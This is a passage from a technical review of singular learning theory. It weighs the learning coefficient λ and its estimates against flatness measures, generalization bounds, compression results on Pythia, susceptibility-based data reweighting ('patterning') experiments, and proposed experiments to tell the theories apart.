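More recent studies have found measures that do much better. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) propose the soft rank of the Hessian, which is the effective dimensionality Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α) with α set to the strength of weight decay. They trained three small architectures on three image datasets, using 5,000 to 20,000 examples and varying weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed each measure from the training data, with a standard approximation to the Hessian.

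| Measure | τ with the generalization gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 | 91% |
| Sum of the eigenvalues (trace) | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

This is the nearest thing to evidence about how λ̂ would perform, because λ̂ is about half the effective dimensionality where the loss is close to quadratic. The two theories also agree on the size of the gap in the simplest case. Shoham and colleagues prove that the expected gap approaches the soft rank divided by n if the network's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies and some other conditions hold. When α is tiny and the loss rises as a sum of squares, this ratio is 2λ/n. In a regular model, half of the gap is the excess loss on new data, λ/n, and the other half comes from fitting noise in the training data.

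A good score for λ̂ on these networks would therefore not favor singular learning theory over soft rank. Shoham and colleagues also report one τ per measure, not one per setting, so differences in architecture or amount of data could explain part of the correlation. Soft rank predicted less well for networks that overfitted more.

*Rényi Sharpness* proposes a measure of how unevenly the curvature is spread over the directions in one layer. Let pᵢ be the share of eigenvalue hᵢ in the sum of all the eigenvalues. Rényi sharpness is minus the entropy

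H = [1/(1 − q)] · log Σ pᵢ^q,

where the order q determines how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number changes nothing.

Rényi sharpness and λ can favor different solutions. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic and one layer has Hessian eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 at one solution and 1, 1, 0, 0 at another. The Rényi entropies are log 4 and log 2, so Rényi sharpness favors the first solution because its curvature is more even. λ is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so λ favors the second, as does soft rank. Comparing all three measures in one experiment would show whether completely flat directions help or hurt.

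The experiments covered ResNets and a vision transformer on three image datasets, with varied learning rates, optimizers and weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated with the gap more strongly than the trace, the weight norm and several other measures did. But for each comparison, the researchers plotted the order q that gave the highest correlation. They also have a rule for choosing between orders above and below 1 from the shape of the spectrum, and it agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. So the choice is not arbitrary, but the published correlations still benefit from it. (Two of the rivals had a similar advantage, with 13 perturbation sizes to choose from.)

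Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures and tested all 16 pairs on networks with small training losses. If one network is lower on both measures than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The contradiction rate is how often this prediction fails, and guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

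Cheng and colleagues' results depended strongly on the distance over which they measured sharpness. For a ResNet18 without batch normalization (layers that rescale the network's internal signals), the Hessian trace and the weight norm gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%. The rate fell to 3.4% when they replaced the trace with the average rise in loss after randomly changing each weight by about half its size. A linear fit to this new measure and the weight norm explained 68% of the variation in the gap, up from 21% with the trace.

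The choice of complexity measure mattered most when four architectures were pooled. Combined with the same large-distance sharpness, the weight norm gave a contradiction rate of 29.9%, while the function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs, not its weights, gave 2.1%. The combination of function norm and sharpness still failed for a WideResNet without batch normalization, where the rate was 31.3%.

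The contradiction rate excludes every pair of networks where sharpness and complexity disagree, so a low rate does not mean the two measures can rank all the networks. Still, the result on distance is encouraging for λ̂, which also measures the average rise in loss at some distance from the solution. But it also shows that a measure that makes no use of singularities is a strong rival to λ̂.

### What relabelling the weights changes

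Rescaling the one-neuron chain changed its Hessian but not its λ. λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible relabelling of the weights, so this advantage over ordinary flatness is general. For example, the chain with loss (u·v − 1)², u = 10 and v = 0.1 can also be written with the weights a = u/10 and b = 10v or, if both weights are positive, with their product s and ratio t. The last column gives the quadratic formula's value for λ̂ when γ/(nβ), the pull relative to the data, is 10, as in Urdshals and colleagues' experiments.

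| Labels | Values | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalue | λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, v | 10, 0.1 | 200 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| a = u/10, b = 10v | 1, 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| s = uv, t = u/v | 1, 100 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.08 |

λ stays the same because a smooth relabelling stretches volumes near a solution by a factor that stays between two positive limits. That can change the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent. Dinh and colleagues used rescalings like the one from (a, b) to (u, v) in 2017 to show that networks which generalize well can have arbitrarily sharp minima.

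Some rival measures share part of this advantage. Rescaling between layers does not affect adaptive sharpness or Rényi sharpness, and the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum does not change under any smooth reparametrization. Shoham and colleagues add that Dinh's argument does not apply to training with weight decay, because rescaling changes the weight penalty but not the function the network computes.

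The last column shows a bigger problem for anyone who uses λ̂. The estimate includes a pull toward the solution that depends on distances between weights, so λ̂ differs sixfold between labellings of the same network even though λ stays the same. Only λ has the advantage, and nobody can measure it directly in a large network.

### Muta and Imaizumi's bounds

The λ/n law covers only Bayesian learners. Muta and Imaizumi use λ to bound the generalization gap of any method that ends up close enough to a globally best solution. They first prove that the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, r, is at most 2λ. The proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends on the other coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the remainder's contribution is never negative.

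They then count how many small balls it takes to cover all the loss functions that weights near the solution can produce. For balls of radius τ (here a distance, not a correlation), this covering number is at most

(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where L is a constant and ρ depends on the size of the neighborhood. Fewer balls mean fewer different ways to fit noise. The resulting bound on the gap is

96·√(2λLB/n) + two smaller terms,

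where B is the largest possible loss in the neighborhood. The total number of weights does not appear explicitly. The proof requires an analytic loss, a model that can reach the best possible loss, and a condition on the gradients that holds for the usual log loss.

The bound is far too loose to use on real networks. If L and B are both 1, its main term drops below 1 only when n, the number of examples, exceeds about 18,000 times λ. With a λ of 5,000, that is 92 million examples.

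The bound also does not need λ. In the proof, the exponent of the covering number is first r, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Muta and Imaizumi then replace r with 2λ, which is never smaller, so the version with r, the older measure, is always at least as tight. In one of their examples, the model is the product of a 10-by-2 matrix and a 2-by-3 matrix. At one solution, r and 2λ are both 14, while at another r is 12 and 2λ is still 14. Singular learning theory and the eigenvalue count therefore give different values at the second solution, but using 2λ there only makes the bound weaker.

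Another example shows a limit on how well a local learning coefficient can track test error. A linear network with three weight matrices outputs zero if any of the matrices is zero. For matrices of sizes 3-by-5, 2-by-3 and 1-by-2, the paper's formula gives a λ of 5/2 when the first matrix is zero, 3/2 when the second is, and 1 when the third is. All three networks compute the same function, so they have the same test error. The bound can differ between them because it covers all nearby networks, not all of which compute that function.

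Muta and Imaizumi show that a low λ implies few curved directions, which theories of flatness already associated with good generalization, so their work mostly translates λ into older measures. In their experiments with smooth GELU neurons, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. The results did not clearly support this limit for ReLU neurons, which do not meet the theorem's conditions.

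### Compressing language models

A more complex network should also be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues connect compressibility to λ through a two-part code. A sender and a receiver share an architecture, and the sender transmits a description of a model, followed by the data encoded using the model's probabilities. With n examples, the model only needs to be accurate to an excess loss of about 1/n. Weights that accurate fill a fraction V(1/n) of the weight space, so the model's description has length about −log V(1/n). The total message is then longer than the ideal code's by λ log n plus smaller terms, which is the same penalty as in the free energy.

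Practical compression often works by rounding each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values, which is called quantization. By comparing the volume of a grid cell with the volume of good weights, Urdshals and colleagues estimate that keeping the rise in loss below ε takes

b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. Halving ε then costs λ/d extra bits per weight, compared with half a bit in a regular model. The argument is informal, because a cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of a long, thin region of good weights.

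They tested the connection on the Pythia models, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding intervals, n_q, that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This limit is generous, as it lets the typical probability of the correct next word fragment fall by about 40%. In every model, n_q increased almost linearly with λ̂ over a large part of training (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints.

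The relationship was weaker for other kinds of compression. In factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly had to keep more parameters, but the curve leveled off late in training for the model with 6.9 billion parameters. When the researchers added random noise proportional to each weight, checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less of it. With noise of the same size for every weight, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training. The results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

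Urdshals and colleagues regard the quantization result as an independent check that λ̂ carries information about complexity in large models. The result supports that claim, but the study does not compare λ̂ with any rival measure on the same checkpoints. Training time is the main thing that varies along each curve. λ̂ rises with training in most of the models, and plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves, so any quantity that grows steadily during training could produce a similar fit.

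The result also does not confirm the formula. The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, proportional to λ, but the straight lines are for n_q itself. The formula also predicts far too few bits. With ε = 0.5, a λ of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, it gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, although a weight that can take two values needs one bit. Either λ̂ is much too low or the volume argument is too loose, or both.

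Description-length theory without singularities predicts part of the pattern. Its classical version gives every checkpoint the same leading cost, (d/2) log n, so that term cannot explain any change during training. But it also has a smaller term for curvature, and sharper solutions need more precise weights. At a minimum, rounding to a grid with spacing Δ raises a quadratic loss by about

Tr(H)·Δ²/24,

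where Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a fixed range of weights, the number of intervals needed is therefore proportional to √Tr(H).

At the settings used for Pythia, λ̂ may be measuring much the same thing as ordinary flatness. On a quadratic loss, an eigenvalue h far below 10 adds about h/20 to λ̂, so if nearly all the eigenvalues are that small, λ̂ is close to Tr(H)/20. If flatness explains the result, n_q should then rise with the square root of λ̂, which can look like a straight line over a narrow range. This is only a rough guide, because a rise in loss of 0.5 may be too large for the quadratic approximation. Varying ε would separate the two accounts better, because halving it requires an extra half a bit per weight if the loss is quadratic, but an extra λ/d bits per weight under Urdshals and colleagues' formula. They repeated the experiment at several values of ε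 but reported only that the curves kept a similar shape.

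## Changing the training data to choose which solution is learned

Training time alone could explain why λ̂ and compressibility rose together in the Pythia models. An intervention can rule out this kind of shared cause. The experimenter uses the theory to choose a change in the training data, predicts which solution will become more common, and trains new networks with everything else unchanged. If the prediction is correct, the data change must have caused the shift. The theory's explanation for the shift can still be in doubt, because the new examples may differ from the old ones in more than their effect on λ.

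*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the general strategy of treating SGD as an idealized Bayesian learner, deriving predictions, and checking them on networks trained with SGD. The most direct attempt so far is *Patterning*, published by George Wang and Daniel Murfet in January 2026.

### Susceptibilities

Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the posterior. Now move a small fraction h of the total weight in the training data to one example x. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average responds:

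χ_x = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov[φ, ℓ_x − L].

Here ℓ_x is the loss on example x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over the posterior. Giving x more weight shifts the posterior away from parameter settings that do unusually badly on x. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. An experimenter can therefore estimate the effect of every example without retraining by sampling weights near a trained network and recording the losses.

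If φ is the excess loss near a solution, nβ⟨φ⟩ is the estimate λ̂. *Structural Inference* (2025) therefore describes the susceptibility as a kind of "rate of change" of the local learning coefficient. But the two differ because φ still uses the loss on the old data. For example, a model with one parameter w might have an average loss of w² and a loss of 3w² on one example. Shifting a tenth of the training distribution to that example changes the average loss to 1.2w². The posterior narrows and nβ⟨w²⟩ falls from 0.50 to 0.42, but λ and λ̂ for the new loss are both still 0.50, so finding how λ̂ changed requires measuring it again on the new data.

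With several quantities and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per quantity and one column per example. Leaving out the factor nβ, a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the averages by

dμ = χ · dh.

Patterning reverses this calculation. The experimenter specifies the desired change dμ and uses the pseudo-inverse of χ to find the smallest dh that should produce it. Suppose four training examples have susceptibilities (1, 0, −1, 0) at solution A and (0, 1, 0, −1) at solution B. To lower A's average by 1 and raise B's by 1, the examples' weights should change by (−½, ½, ½, −½), which is half the difference obtained by subtracting A's row from B's. Wang and Murfet call that difference the susceptibility gap, and it gives the right direction whenever the rows have equal length and are uncorrelated.

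If A and B fit the data equally well, adding examples that raise B's λ should therefore make A more common.

### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network can use either of two rules. The nesting rule accepts a string if every bracket has a partner in the right order. The counting rule accepts it if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the training data perfectly.

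The rules disagree on strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Li and colleagues held these strings out of training and used them as a test. A network's test score is the share of them it rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%. The scores clustered near these two values, and a third cluster came from networks whose answer depended only on the first bracket. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in three-layer networks but the nesting rule more common in two-layer ones.

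Wang and Murfet took 30 of these networks and measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. They compared the three networks with the highest test scores with the three lowest, and two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. They had high susceptibility in the nesting networks, so adding them should raise the λ of nesting and favor counting.
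- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in `))()()`. They had high susceptibility in the counting networks, so adding them should favor nesting.

Wang and Murfet wrote programs to generate more strings of each kind instead of applying the calculated weights to existing strings. The original data had 200,000 strings, half of them correct. For one new dataset, they replaced 36,600 incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. Both rules still label every string correctly.

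They then measured λ̂ for 15 of the original networks on the new data and trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| | Original data | Almost nested added | Almost equal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for λ | – | rises for nesting | rises for counting |
| Measured λ̂ | – | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | fell for both, more for nesting |
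| Average test score of new networks | 31.0% | 0.4% | 49.7% |

With almost nested strings added, all 100 networks learned to count. The other scores, 31.0% and 49.7%, correspond to roughly 31 and 50 networks out of 100 that learned nesting, although some networks fall between the two rules. The rise is at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The forecast for λ failed on the second dataset. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason, illustrated by the example with w² and 3w², is that a susceptibility can differ from the change in λ̂ even when the data change is tiny. The gap between the two measured λ̂ values did move in favor of nesting, so λ̂ measured on the new data gives the right direction for both datasets, though guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

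### Other ways to choose the same strings

Someone who had never heard of λ might have made the same forecasts. `(())))` and `))()()` each have two extra closing brackets, so they should be about equally hard for a network that counts. They are very different for a network that checks nesting, because `))()()` breaks the rule at the first bracket and `(())))` doesn't break it until the fifth. Almost nested strings therefore make nesting harder to learn, and almost equal strings make nesting easier to learn.

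The added strings may also make the nesting networks less accurate, which would break the assumption that both solutions have the same loss. Only about 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested, and a network could get 500 of these strings wrong and still be right on 99.75% of the original data. In the new dataset, they make up 18% of the examples. Even small errors on them would change the free energy more than a difference in λ would. With 200,000 examples, a loss difference of 0.001 changes the free energy by 200, while a difference of 10 in λ changes it by 122. To rule this explanation out, an experimenter would have to compare the losses of the original nesting and counting networks on the added strings.

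Taken strictly, the parameter–function map account predicts no shift, because both rules fit all three datasets and the odds between them should stay at their prior value. The disappearance of nesting counts against this version of the account if the networks follow the rules exactly. But if many "nesting" networks only approximate the rule, the added strings exclude some of those approximations, and the result is compatible with the account.

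Influence functions are an older way to estimate how a training example affects a trained model. The classical formula for the effect of giving example x more weight is

−∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_x,

where H is the Hessian of the total training loss. A neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse, so researchers use approximations. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the formula with −Cov[ℓ_x, φ], which is the susceptibility without the subtraction of the average loss. In regular models, its leading term is the classical formula. In a test on photographs, it and a standard approximation to the classical formula picked similar or identical training images as the most influential.

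The choice of φ therefore sets the bracket experiment apart. A user of influence functions could set φ to the loss on strings like `))((`, labeled by the nesting rule, and look for training strings that lower it, but this would require test strings on which the rules disagree. Wang and Murfet also needed such strings, but only to find out which networks used which rule.

With φ equal to the training loss, the classical formula gives zero at a minimum, because the gradient of φ vanishes there. The susceptibility does not vanish. If the losses are quadratic over the sampled region, it is

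χ_x = −½ · Tr[H·Σ·(H_x − H)·Σ],

where H and H_x are now the Hessians of the average loss and of the loss on x, and Σ is the covariance of the sampled weights. This expression contains only second derivatives, so a theory of flatness could produce the same ranking of strings. Comparing this ranking with the sampled one would show whether anything beyond ordinary curvature contributed.

### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

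Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used the small language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had tracked. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, and it continues repeated sequences using what researchers call an induction circuit. For each word fragment in the training text, Wang and Murfet calculated the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads. Earlier work had found that the second-largest pattern of variation in these susceptibilities separates repeated sequences, which the circuit can predict, from other text.

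Each fragment got a score along this pattern. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the fragments most typical of repetition by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier. They expected the circuit to form later or not at all with low multipliers, and sooner with high ones.

Both happened. With weight 0, induction heads hardly formed, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated sequences was about a tenth of normal. With weights 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier. Models with weight 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with weight 4 often had three. In the first model of each group, the pattern accounted for 0.98% of the variation at weight 0, 2.96% at weight 1 and 2.16% at weight 4. Since this share was lower at weight 4 than at weight 1, it does not simply measure the circuit's strength.

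Removing the reward for copying should reduce copying under almost any theory of learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that a simple rule is enough, using models with a billion weights. They ignored the loss wherever a fragment completed a repeat of an earlier pair, which excluded 31.7% of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model trained without the loss from the same number of randomly chosen fragments scored 93.5%, so the effect came from which fragments were excluded.

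*Patterning* reports no such control for either experiment. Its method also required far more computation, since calculating the susceptibilities for the language model took about 500 times as much as training it. The language model experiment also doesn't test the preference for low λ, because it changes the reward for one circuit instead of choosing between two equally accurate solutions.

### A larger model, but without λ

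In a much larger follow-up, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked with a reward model of nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones, and it often gives higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark has hard pairs, where the wrong answer has this style, and easy pairs, where the right one does. Wang and colleagues calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on the benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

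Over five runs, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. In a single run, reweighting by length alone overshot, with 72.0% on hard pairs and 46.3% on easy ones. It also lowered the score on a second benchmark by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. Wang and colleagues point out that they did not tune the length rule, so a better version might do as well as patterning.

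Susceptibilities thus did better than one crude common-sense approach. But φ was a benchmark loss, not an estimate of λ. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also always used the loss on some dataset as φ. Wang and colleagues say their method can be read as data selection by influence functions. Its success does not show that λ matters, but it is informative about influence functions, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of changing a language model's data.

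### What would show that λ did the work

The bracket experiment does best on the second of the four checks, because Wang and Murfet derived the direction of each shift from measurements on networks they had already trained, before training new ones. It does worse on the others. The forecast needs an added assumption, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis, that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors. Their results support this hypothesis only if λ, not the difficulty of the strings, caused the shifts. Several rival theories allow the same results. It is also unclear whether the experiment met the theory's conditions, because the data changes were large and the losses may have differed. The sampler also used a strong pull toward each solution, which can distort λ̂.

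The most useful control would add equal numbers of strings to two datasets, with the same length, the same difference in counts and the same losses under both solutions, but with large susceptibility gaps in one dataset and small gaps in the other. If only the strings with large gaps changed which rule the networks learned, difficulty would no longer explain the result.

Wang and Murfet's measurements contain good candidates. The strings with the most extreme gaps in favor of nesting were correctly nested and had no obvious common feature. Wang and Murfet set them aside because the almost equal strings were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. A person would have no reason to choose those particular nested strings, so a shift toward nesting after adding more of them would be much harder to explain by common sense. The experimenter would still need to check whether influence functions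 or the Hessian formula would identify the same strings.

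## Experiments that would separate the theories

Most experiments so far have relied on the estimate λ̂ for networks whose true λ is unknown. A stricter test uses a network whose λ mathematicians have already derived, so that researchers can make the prediction before any training or sampling.

### Networks with known coefficients

The learning coefficient, λ, is known exactly for deep linear networks, but these networks are poorly suited to finding distinctive predictions. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks always equals half the number of independent conditions that define the nearby set of best solutions. In other networks it can be lower. Several results from 2026 widen the choice of networks with exact coefficients.

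*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for computing the learning coefficient λ of any model with two weights whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial. The algorithm marks the exponents of each term on a grid, adds everything above and to the right of them, and fills in the convex hull. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), λ is 1/δ. For w1⁴w2², the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ is 1/4. Some polynomials need a change of variables first. For (w1 − w2)², the grid gives λ = 1, but substituting u = w1 − w2 turns the loss into u² and gives the correct value, 1/2. The algorithm always stops, whereas older methods could keep changing variables forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also found that λ can fall as layers are added to a polynomial network that reuses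 its weights.

In an attention head, two matrices with d rows and k columns, the query and key matrices, determine which parts of the input the head looks at. Only their product matters. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, derive λ when the rest of the network is frozen and the target product has rank r:

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2.

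For d = 64, k = 16 and r = 8, λ is 696, compared with 1,024 for half the number of weights and 480 for half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. The formula holds where the unused columns of both matrices are zero, and only if different products of the two matrices give different attention patterns. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet checked it by sampling.

The most useful case for these tests is a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden neurons,

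f(x) = Σ a_h · tanh(b_h·x),

when the true output is zero plus noise. Yuki Kurumadani, in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, describes a shopping rule that gives the exact λ here. A customer with a budget of H buys the cheapest items first, with one item available at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on. The number of items, counting fractions, is 2λ. Three neurons pay for one item and two thirds of the next, so λ is 5/6. A hundred neurons pay for ten items, so λ is 5, although the network has 200 weights. The prices are the powers of x in the series for tanh.

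With more inputs, the rule gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. For the product of two 10-by-10 matrices and a target of zero, it gives 50 instead of the correct 37.5.

### Forecasting when the posterior switches

Suppose solution B has a loss lower than solution A's by ΔL = 0.01 but a learning coefficient higher by Δλ = 5. Singular learning theory predicts that the posterior will switch from A to B when n·ΔL = Δλ·log n, which here happens at about n = 4,170 examples. The polygon experiment of 2023 tested a prediction of this kind, but using half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues in place of the learning coefficient would have given the same answer.

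A better pair would have different kinds of minima. The loss would rise as w⁴ in 20 directions around A and as w² in 20 directions around B, and it would be flat in any others. Then λ is 5 for A and 10 for B, while half the eigenvalue count is 0 for A and 10 for B. The eigenvalue count therefore predicts a switch at about 9,120 examples. The classical penalty is the same for both solutions, so it would favor B almost from the start.

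The main confound is the bounded term of the free energy, which the forecast leaves out. An extra constant of 10 in A's favor moves the switch to about 5,290 examples, and one of 10 in B's favor moves it to about 3,000. A constant of this size can easily arise, since B's free energy goes up by 10 if the loss is 2.7 times as steep as assumed in each of B's 20 directions. Only a constant of about 46 could make singular learning theory's forecast match that of the eigenvalue count, so even a rough limit on the constant would be enough to distinguish the two forecasts.

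An experimenter can measure the free energy of each region separately. This means confining a sampler to the region, raising the inverse temperature β from 0 to 1 in small steps, and adding up the average total loss along the way. Comparing the results for n and 2n examples removes the constant altogether, because doubling the data changes the log odds for B by

n·ΔL − Δλ·log 2.

The second term is 3.5 if λ is right and 6.9 if the eigenvalue count is right. A measurement far from the formula's prediction would show that the formula fails at these amounts of data, even for a Bayesian learner.

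Averaging over datasets matters too. If B is the true function and the noise is Gaussian, the difference in loss between A and B varies from example to example with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 4,170 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 9, which moves the switch in a single dataset by around 1,000 examples. Averaging over a hundred datasets reduces that error to about 100 examples.

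Mean-field theory can also predict an abrupt change. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies the posterior of two-layer networks, sampled with SGLD. Its theory predicts how much data or how little noise is needed before the neurons abruptly align with the target. The basic version gets the onset roughly right but underestimates how much the network's predictions then improve. Adding a mechanism by which neurons increasingly concentrate on useful inputs made the theory match the measured learning curves. Experiments should therefore compare a forecast from λ with a mean-field forecast for the same network, not only with the classical penalty.

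### Setting degeneracy against curvature

Suppose two minima each have a single parameter w, one a shallow bowl with loss 0.01w² and the other a flat-bottomed valley with loss w⁴. With a flat prior and n examples, their posterior probabilities are proportional to 17.7/n^(1/2) and 1.81/n^(1/4), which are equal at about 9,100 examples.

| | 0.01w² | w⁴ | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 | w⁴ |
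| Second derivative at the minimum | 0.02 | 0 | w⁴ |
| Width of the region with loss below 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.01w² |
| Posterior weight at n = 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.01w² |
| Posterior weight at n = 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | w⁴ |

This pair separates λ from the volume at a fixed tolerance, but not from the Hessian, because both λ and the Hessian are smaller for w⁴. A pair of losses with two weights separates λ from the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The sum is smaller for 0.01(w1² + w2²) than for w1² (0.04 against 2), while λ is smaller for w1² (1/2 against 1). The number of nonzero eigenvalues is also smaller for w1², so this second pair doesn't separate that number from λ.

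The three-neuron tanh network separates λ from all of these measures. Its output is zero when all six weights are zero, and also when only the output weights a_h are zero. Around a typical solution where only the output weights are zero, the loss grows quadratically in three directions, so λ is 3/2. At the origin, λ is 5/6 and the Hessian is zero.

The test compares the posterior weight of a region around the origin with that of a region around a typical solution, first with 10,000 examples and then with a million. Singular learning theory predicts that the odds in favor of the origin will grow by a factor of about 100^(2/3), or 22. Counting eigenvalues at the two points instead predicts a factor of 100^(3/2), or 1,000. An advocate of flatness could object that the origin is a special point and count eigenvalues at typical solutions near it. Those solutions also have three eigenvalues, the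 same number as the typical solution in the other region, so this count predicts that the odds will not grow.

The network has only six weights, so numerical integration can replace the sampler. For the Bayesian learner, the factor of 22 is proven in the limit of infinite data, so a different result would only show that there was too little data to approach that limit. The amount of data is therefore the main confound. With inputs between −1 and 1, noise of variance 1 and weights of about 1, the x³ term has no noticeable effect until there are roughly 800 examples. It would be more informative to train the same network with SGD on noisy labels and count how often it settles near the origin. If SGD stayed at typical solutions, or if how often it settled near the origin depended on the Hessian rather than λ, that would count against using λ to predict what training finds.

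Two partial attempts show what can go wrong. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, λ̂ and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues diverged too late to show which of them tracks test error. Lakkapragada's estimates of λ for polynomials of increasing degree were too low. These models are regular, so λ is half the number of coefficients. The proposed explanation, that different polynomials become identical when the inputs lie in a bounded interval, cannot be right because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. Weak curvature is a likelier cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of x²⁰ is about 2·10⁻¹⁴, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss, and an estimator can easily fail to distinguish that direction from a truly flat one.

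### Changing the weights but not the functions

If λ matters, rewriting a network so that its λ changes should change what it learns, even if it can still express exactly the same functions. The polynomial example from the debate with Skalse provides a small test. The model

f(x) = 1 + s(x⁴ − 1) + t³ + (1 − s)²·t

can express every function of the form c + s·x⁴. If all training inputs are x = 1, with noisy labels around 1, λ is lowest at s = 1, where the function is x⁴. Replacing (1 − s)² with s² leaves the set of functions unchanged but moves the lowest λ to s = 0, where the function is the constant 1.

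With 1,000 examples, a flat prior and squared-error loss, the posterior puts about ten times as much weight within 0.1 of s = 1 as within 0.1 of s = 0. The rewritten model reverses these odds. Description length favors the constant function in both versions. If networks trained with SGD learned the constant function in both versions, that would count against λ as a predictor of what they learn.

Rewriting the model also changes the prior probability of each function, which confounds the test. A Bayesian learner's predictions depend only on its distribution over functions, so adjusting the prior to keep that distribution fixed would make the effect disappear. The test therefore cannot separate λ from a version of the parameter–function map account that measures how much weight space each function occupies. Flatness theories also predict the reversal, because the loss is flattest where λ is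 lowest. The test can still rule out the idea that only the simplicity of the function itself matters.

A larger version could use the tanh network with ten inputs and 100 neurons, fitted to data from a three-neuron network. Cubing every output weight leaves the set of functions unchanged but lowers the upper bound on λ from 65 to about 33, because each idle neuron adds 1/6 instead of 1/2. If λ itself falls similarly, a Bayesian learner should make smaller errors on data from small networks but not on data that need all 100 neurons.

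*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) comes close to a test of this kind. It describes experiments on linear regression with too few examples to determine the coefficients, where each coefficient is a product of L weights. Gradient descent got close to the sparse true solution with L = 2, but no method did with L = 1. When there is enough data to determine the coefficients, each one contributes 1/2 to λ whatever the depth, and only the multiplicity changes, so λ does not explain why depth made such a difference.

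Levine poses a related problem about modular addition. Trained networks usually solve modular addition with waves of particular frequencies, and Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest λ has this form. The smallest open case is addition modulo 5 with nine squaring neurons, or 135 weights. If someone found a different kind of solution with a lower λ, experimenters could check which kind networks learn.

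### Changing the optimizer

If the posterior determines what networks learn, changing the optimizer while keeping the data and architecture fixed should have little effect on what they learn. The one exception is the equal-noise model of SGD. In that model, the odds of finding the solution with the lower λ grow as (S/η)^Δλ, where S is the batch size and η is the learning rate.

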